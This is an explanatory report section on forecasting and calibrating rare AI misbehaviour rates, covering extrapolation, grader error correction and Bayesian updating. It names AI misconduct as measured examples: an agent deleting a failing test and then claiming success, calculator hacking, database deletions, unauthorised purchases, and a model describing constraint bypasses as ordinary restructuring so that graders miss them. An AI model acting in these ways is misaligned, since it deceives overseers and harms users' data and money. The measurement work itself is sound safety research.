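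Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the score tends to rise by a fixed amount each time the prompts become ten times rarer. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. This invented example uses two points instead of ten:

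| Prompts this risky or worse | Chance of failure per attempt | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | Extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | Extrapolated |

A tester who saw no prompt fail more than 5% of the time would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail more than a quarter of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have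 been off by far more than a factor of ten. In most of these tests, the "failure" was the model producing one fixed sentence, because calculating that probability takes little compute.

Schwarzer and Niekum state the method's two assumptions, that the line stays straight and that the test prompts include the kinds that turn out worst. They checked the method on real WildChat messages marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply opens with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 messages, a test set of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the milder kinds.

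Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures fall on the line used to forecast them. In a game where the model must protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and caution that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

These forecasts also mainly concern the worst prompt. Jones and colleagues use the same line to estimate how many prompts are risky and whether any reply will be harmful, but a field rate depends on the whole mix of prompts. No one has yet compared estimates from any of the methods in this section with rates in a released product.

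### Rates that can be checked only after harm

It takes about 8 observed failures to measure a rate to within a factor of two, and about 24 to measure it to within a factor of 1.5, whatever the rate is. Eight cases of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 turn up in about 23,000 turns and harm hardly anyone, but by the time 8 database deletions have been observed, 8 customers may have lost their data.

A few failures can be enough to contradict a forecast, but supporting one takes much more data. If a developer predicted one severe failure per 10 million conversations and two occurred in the first million, the forecast would almost certainly be wrong, since the chance of that under the forecast is about 0.5%. Supporting the forecast would require 30 million conversations without a failure. If the true rate were ten times higher than predicted, about 30 failures would occur in that many conversations.

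A company can sometimes count a coding agent's failures without anyone being harmed. If a sandbox blocks a command that would have deleted a user's files, the company can still count the attempt. This doesn't work for replies that cause harm when read, such as encouragement of self-harm, unless a filter catches them first. It also doesn't work for agents with full access, where the first sign of a rare destructive command may be the missing files.

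## What would calibrating laboratory rates against field data require?

Where failures are common enough to count without much harm, a developer can check its forecasts, provided it measures the same thing before and after release. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 came closer to this than any other published work. A full procedure would have six steps:

1. Write one definition of each misbehaviour and freeze it.
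2. Choose one exposure unit, such as an assistant turn.
3. Use one grader before and after release, and measure how often it errs.
4. Register the forecasts publicly before release.
5. Fix the dates of the field measurement in advance.
6. Publish every comparison, including those where the forecast was badly wrong.

### Freezing what counts

Definitions need to specify how to classify cases that fit more than one category. In a session from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an agent updating a project's tests deleted one that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. Transluce classifies this as overselling success, but a grader could also call it reward hacking. If a developer moved such cases from one category to the other between making the forecasts and checking them, one forecast would look too high and the other too low, even though the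 agent had behaved exactly as predicted.

Lab and field rates also need a common unit of exposure. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of public sessions. If each session had 20 agent turns, the rate per turn could be anywhere from 0.09% (one bad turn in each affected session) to 1.8% (every turn bad), so the session rate could not be used to confirm a per-turn forecast.

The definition should also include the product's settings. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated workplace applications, with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user before acting. Without the policy, 18.8% of Sol's runs and 3.4% of Astra's had a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase. With the policy, which is on by default, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy but 2.7 times with it, so a forecast based on tests without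 the policy would overstate the improvement in the default product.

### What grader error does to a rate

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some real cases, and it flags some harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship for language models that act as graders:

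measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Take a grader that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10 harmless replies in every 100,000. Most people would call it excellent. Its readings, per 100,000 replies, would be:

| True rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
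| 5 | 4.5 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A true rate of 10 is measured as 19. If a new model halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall only to 14.5, which looks like an improvement of about a quarter. Even a model with a true rate of zero would have a measured rate of 10.

Using the same grader for the forecast and the field data doesn't remove this problem and can make it harder to see. Suppose the true rates were 5 for the forecast and 10 for the field, an error factor of 2. The measured rates would be 14.5 and 19, an error factor of 1.3. Some of OpenAI's published error factors may be too small for this reason.

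OpenAI's graders must produce fewer false alarms than this one in the rarer categories, because the false-alarm rate can't exceed the measured rate. GPT-5.4's measured rate of evaluation awareness was 2.2 per 100,000 turns, so that grader can wrongly flag at most about 2 turns per 100,000. The measured rate for fabricated facts was 322 per 100,000, which leaves room for many more false alarms.

### Correcting the reading

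Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For a reading of 19, this gives (19 − 10) ÷ 0.9, or 10. But the answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the grader made 5 false alarms per 100,000 instead of 10, the corrected rate would be 15.6. With 15 false alarms it would be 4.4, and with 20 it would be negative. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 10 per 100,000 directly, people would have to label hundreds of thousands of harmless replies.

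Researchers who count rare events in other records have the same difficulty. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses an AI model to find pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, warns that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, almost any imperfection in detection produces more false positives than true cases and makes the corrected count meaningless. It therefore applies the correction only to reports that an earlier filter had selected, about 78% of which were real cases. Most misbehaviours that OpenAI tracks are far rarer than one in a thousand.

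A developer can do something similar by having people read every flagged reply. In 700,000 turns, the grader above would raise about 133 flags, and readers would find that 63 were real. This removes the false alarms without needing to know their rate. It doesn't recover the 7 real cases that the grader missed, which are too rare to find by reading the nearly 700,000 unflagged replies at random. To estimate how many cases the grader misses, the developer could read more of the replies that it almost flagged and reweight the result, or plant known cases in the sample and count how many it catches. Planted cases are easy to make, but they are probably easier to catch than real ones, so they would tend to overstate the grader's sensitivity.

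The choice of replies for this check also matters. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that a grader may err more often on some kinds of content, such as high-risk material. Error rates from a convenient set of examples would then be wrong for the traffic as a whole. The paper's remedy is to draw the checked examples from the same random sample as the main estimate, with the same weights.

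Human labels matter most when the measured rate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that judged AI agents handling real transactions, and estimated that it caught roughly 20% of defect patterns (its sensitivity). In one case the judge reported no defects. The paper concludes that a 0% rate alone sets no upper limit on the true rate. Knowing the judge's sensitivity makes a limit possible, but a higher one. No flags in 100,000 replies would normally cap the rate at 3 per 100,000, but with a sensitivity of 20% the cap would be 15. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's replays of GPT-5.6 Sol, which found no calculator hacking.

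Labels collected for one model may not be valid for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them assumes the grader makes the same errors on both models. OpenAI's results on impossible coding tasks are evidence against this assumption for its newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol tends to write openly that it is bypassing a constraint, whereas GPT-6 Astra often describes the same workaround as ordinary restructuring of code. A grader that relies on the model's reasoning could easily catch fewer of Astra's cases. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60% while the true rate stayed at 100 per 100,000, the measured rate would drop from 100 to 70, and the developer would report a false 30% improvement. Each new model therefore needs a fresh set of human labels.

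### Registering the forecast and the window

OpenAI registered a single number for each category. A range would be more useful, because an outcome of 15 neither confirms nor refutes a forecast of 10 unless the forecaster has stated how large an error to expect. If a developer published a 90% range for each of 20 categories, about 18 outcomes should fall inside their ranges.

Zero counts need a rule as well. OpenAI says that its replays can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues handle zeros by adding half a case to the count and one to the sample:

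adjusted rate = (cases + ½) ÷ (replies + 1)

Zero cases in 200,000 replies therefore becomes a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000. The adjustment keeps error factors finite, but the 0.25 comes entirely from the sample size. It would be more honest to register the forecast as "below 1.5 per 100,000", the usual upper limit when a sample of that size contains no cases.

OpenAI also fixed its measurement window in advance, from day 7 to day 21 after the release of GPT-5.4. A window like that would have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI began withdrawing on the fourth day. Starting the count after a week excludes releases bad enough to be withdrawn before then. It would also have missed the first reports of GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions, which came within days. A better plan would measure the first week and the next two weeks separately, and include a public log of changes to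 the system prompt or safeguards. Otherwise a developer could fix a problem on day 5 and then record a low field rate as a successful forecast.

OpenAI has part of a process for publishing forecasts that missed. In September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These reports describe what a model did, but a forecast can miss without any striking behaviour, for example when the developer expects a rate of 2 and finds 35, or expects 45 and finds 17. Leaving out the worst misses would make the forecasts look much more accurate. The replays for GPT-5.4 had an average error factor of about 1.75 across all 20 categories, but it would have been about 1.35 without the four largest errors.

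### Turning a test score into a field rate

A developer that can't replay real conversations may still have scores on a difficult test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests and deployment simulation as separate kinds of measurement, but past models offer a way to connect them. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line through the logarithms of past models' test scores and field rates:

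log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of bad responses on Challenging Prompts and q is the rate in real use. The intercept β reflects how much harder the test is than ordinary use. The slope α determines how the forecast of q changes with x. If α is 1, doubling x doubles the forecast. If α is 0, x has no effect on it. A negative α means that a higher rate of bad responses on the test predicts a lower rate in use, which would make no sense for a good test.

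The fit is fragile because it has three data points (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) for two parameters. One point is left over to reveal whether a straight line was a sensible choice. The category of help with non-violent crime shows what this does. The three models scored 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% on the test, and their field rates were 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 then scored 0.0%. Refitting the line to the published figures, with one model left out at a time, gives these forecasts for GPT-5.4:

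| Models in the fit | Slope α | Forecast per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Without GPT-5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Without GPT-5.1 | 2.2 | 0.003 |
| Without GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | about 800 |

The measured rate was 11.4. Removing one past model can move the method's forecast from 0.003 to 800, so the other two models constrain the forecast very little.

The zero on the test causes a second problem. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers applied the same half-case adjustment to the test score. Their forecast of 0.7 implies an adjusted score of about 0.16%, which is what a clean run on roughly 320 prompts would give. With no failures on 1,000 prompts, the forecast would have been 0.3, and with none on 100 prompts, it would have been 1.8. The forecast therefore depends on the number of prompts, which has nothing to do with how GPT-5.4 behaves in use. Bad luck on the test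 doesn't explain the miss, because even a true test score of 0.9%, about the highest compatible with no failures in 320 prompts, would give a forecast of only 2.9.

The problem was worse for extremism, where all three past models had perfect scores, so the test could not distinguish them. Their field rates were 0.1, 2.0 and 0.8 per 100,000, with a geometric mean of a little over 0.5. The formula nevertheless forecast 0.1 for GPT-5.4, and the measured rate was 4.6. The slope must have come from something other than failed prompts, probably small differences in how many prompts each model answered.

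For sexual content the slope was negative, about −0.96, because the older models that did worse on the test happened to do better in use. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on the test (6.7% against 3.9%), so the formula predicted that the rate in use would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2.

Several changes would make the mapping more reliable. A developer could estimate one slope for all categories and let only the intercept differ, which for nine categories and three models would mean 27 data points and 10 parameters. It could decline to forecast when a new model's score is far below every past model's score, as happened with non-violent crime. It would also have to rerun the old models on the current test each time, because OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. When models start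 to pass a test perfectly, the developer will replace it with a harder one that has no history of field rates. Rerunning old models on the new test is then the only way to fit a line between scores and field rates, and it works only while the developer can still run those models.

### When the users change

A replay forecast assumes that the new model's users will bring the same mix of requests as the old model's. Williams and colleagues list reasons why they might not, including new third-party tools, world events, seasons, and privacy changes that alter which conversations the developer may use. A developer that can estimate the new mix can correct for it by *reweighting*. It sorts the replayed conversations into types, calculates a rate for each type, and averages the rates using the new shares. In this invented example, people start to give the new model more long tasks:

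| Type of request | Rate per 100,000 turns | Share with old model | Share with new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 5 | 80% | 60% |
| Questions that need a tool | 40 | 15% | 25% |
| Long tasks with many steps | 200 | 5% | 15% |
| Overall rate | | 20 | 43 |

The unweighted forecast would be too low by a factor of more than two, even if the simulator were perfect.

The shares in the last column aren't known before release, but a developer could register the rate for each type of request in advance and fill in the shares afterwards. The check would then show separately whether the model behaved as predicted on each type of request and whether people used it as expected. Separate rates would also help a customer whose use differs from the average. A company that gives a model only long tasks could use the 200 and ignore the 20.

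Reweighting makes a forecast depend on small groups. Of 200,000 replays, 10,000 would be long tasks, with about 20 bad replies among them. Those 20 cases would account for 30 of the 43 in the new forecast, so most of the forecast would have a margin of error of about 45%. Reweighting can't correct for requests that the old conversations don't contain. OpenAI's forecasts from old public chats were worst where use had changed most, and there a developer would also have the fewest old conversations to reweight.

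### Forecasts that prompted a fix

Some forecasts can never be checked because the developer acted on them. OpenAI says it has used deployment simulation to inform mitigations and release decisions. Suppose the replays show 40 false claims of background work per 100,000 turns, so the developer retrains the model. New replays show 12, and the field rate turns out to be 13. The second forecast was good, but the first can't be checked because the model it described was never released. Scoring the first as a miss by a factor of three would be unfair, and leaving it out would hide the method's most useful contribution, which was prompting the retraining.

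The cleanest rule is to register a forecast for every candidate version, score only the version that the developer releases, and list the others as unscored and explain why. For mild behaviours, a developer could also show the unfixed version to a small share of users and measure its rate, as OpenAI did with early A/B tests of GPT-5. This would be hard to justify for encouragement of self-harm.

Using forecasts to decide which models to release also biases the forecasts for the models that pass. Suppose every candidate has a true rate of 10 per 100,000, and the developer estimates it from 100,000 replays and sends back any model with more than 12 cases. About a fifth of the candidates would go back by chance alone. The rest would have an average forecast of 8.8 per 100,000, so their field rates would seem higher than predicted even though nothing was wrong with the simulator. The developer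 can avoid this by drawing a fresh sample of conversations after the decision to release and registering the forecast from that sample.

A developer can test the simulator separately from the forecasts by replaying a released model on its own users' conversations, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4.

### Combining a forecast with early counts

After release, a developer has a forecast and a growing number of real cases. A risk model, meaning an estimate of how much harm to expect, should use both. Statisticians often do this with a *gamma-Poisson update*. It treats the number of cases as a Poisson count, which is what independent rare events produce, and describes the uncertainty about the rate with a gamma distribution. The gamma distribution has a shape, a, and an exposure, b, and its mean is a ÷ b. After K cases in E units of real use, the updated rate is

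updated rate = (a + K) ÷ (b + E)

The forecast therefore has the same effect as a imaginary cases in b units of imaginary use.

For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000. With a shape of 1, b is 1 ÷ 1.7, or 0.59 units of 100,000 turns. The forecast then counts as much as one case seen in 59,000 turns. If the first 100,000 real turns contained 35 cases, which is about the rate that OpenAI measured, the update would be

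(1 + 35) ÷ (0.59 + 1) = 22.7 per 100,000

For a service with 10 million turns a day, the expected number of cases would rise from 170 a day to about 2,270.

The estimate stays well below 35 because the forecast still has 37% of the weight. More data would reduce that. At the same rate over the full 700,000 turns in OpenAI's sample, the estimate would be about 33. How quickly the estimate moves depends on the shape, which expresses how far the developer trusts the forecast:

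| Shape | Forecast counts as | Estimate after 35 cases in 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18,000 turns | 30.0 |
| 1 | 59,000 turns | 22.7 |
| 3.5 | about 200,000 turns | 12.6 |

The last row shows what a developer would get by treating each replayed reply as a real one, since OpenAI's forecast rested on about three cases in 200,000 replays. This is a mistake because more replays reduce chance error but not the simulator's bias, which all of them share.

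Even a shape of 1 makes large errors too unlikely for calculator hacking. It gives odds of about one in a billion that the true rate is 35 or higher, although OpenAI's own record contains an error of that size. A mixture of two gamma distributions can describe a method that is usually wrong by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by a factor of 20 more easily than a single one can. Suppose the developer gives 90% weight to the forecast above and 10% to a gamma distribution with a mean of 50 and a shape of 1, which represents the possibility that the simulator is broken for this behaviour. Before release, the expected rate would be 6.5 instead of 1.7, so the developer would plan for more cases than the replays showed. After 35 cases in 100,000 turns, practically all the weight would move to the broken-simulator case, and the estimate would be 35.3. After only two cases, it would be 1.9. These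 weights are invented, and choosing them properly requires a record of how often such forecasts fail.

K should include only cases that people have confirmed, because 10 false alarms per 100,000 would account for more than a quarter of the 35. If the developer changes the model or its instructions, the updating should start again with a new forecast, because the old count came from a different system.

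### How many forecasts a calibration curve needs

To draw a calibration curve, a developer groups its forecasts by size, such as those around 1, 10 and 100 per 100,000, and compares each group with the rates later observed. It could then tell whether its forecasts are consistently too low for rare behaviours, and by how much.

OpenAI's median error factor of 1.5 gives an idea of how many forecasts this takes. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, 28 forecasts would be enough to estimate a group's average bias to within a factor of about 1.25. Five groups would need 140 forecasts, or seven releases with 20 categories each, if the categories are spread evenly across the groups.

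That is optimistic, because forecasts for the same release aren't independent. They share a simulator and a set of users, so a fault in the software that serves ChatGPT's tools can make several wrong at once. If errors within a release had a correlation of 0.2, and each release supplied four forecasts to a group, the developer would need about 45 forecasts per group, or 12 releases. OpenAI released six main models between November 2025 and September 2026, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, 12 would take nearly two years. Each outcome would also need enough observed failures for a useful comparison, which rules out the rarest behaviours.

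Only OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, and one of them was off by more than a factor of ten. The true share of errors that large could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%, and that share matters more for a risk model than the median error.

Changing the simulator, the graders or the categories restarts the count of comparable forecast and outcome pairs, as OpenAI's new pipeline did between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A developer could rebuild some of the count by running each new simulator on older models and their old conversations. This would produce many pairs quickly, but none would be blind, because the outcomes would already be known. Pooling results from several developers would also help, if they agreed on definitions and developers other than OpenAI also published forecasts and outcomes.
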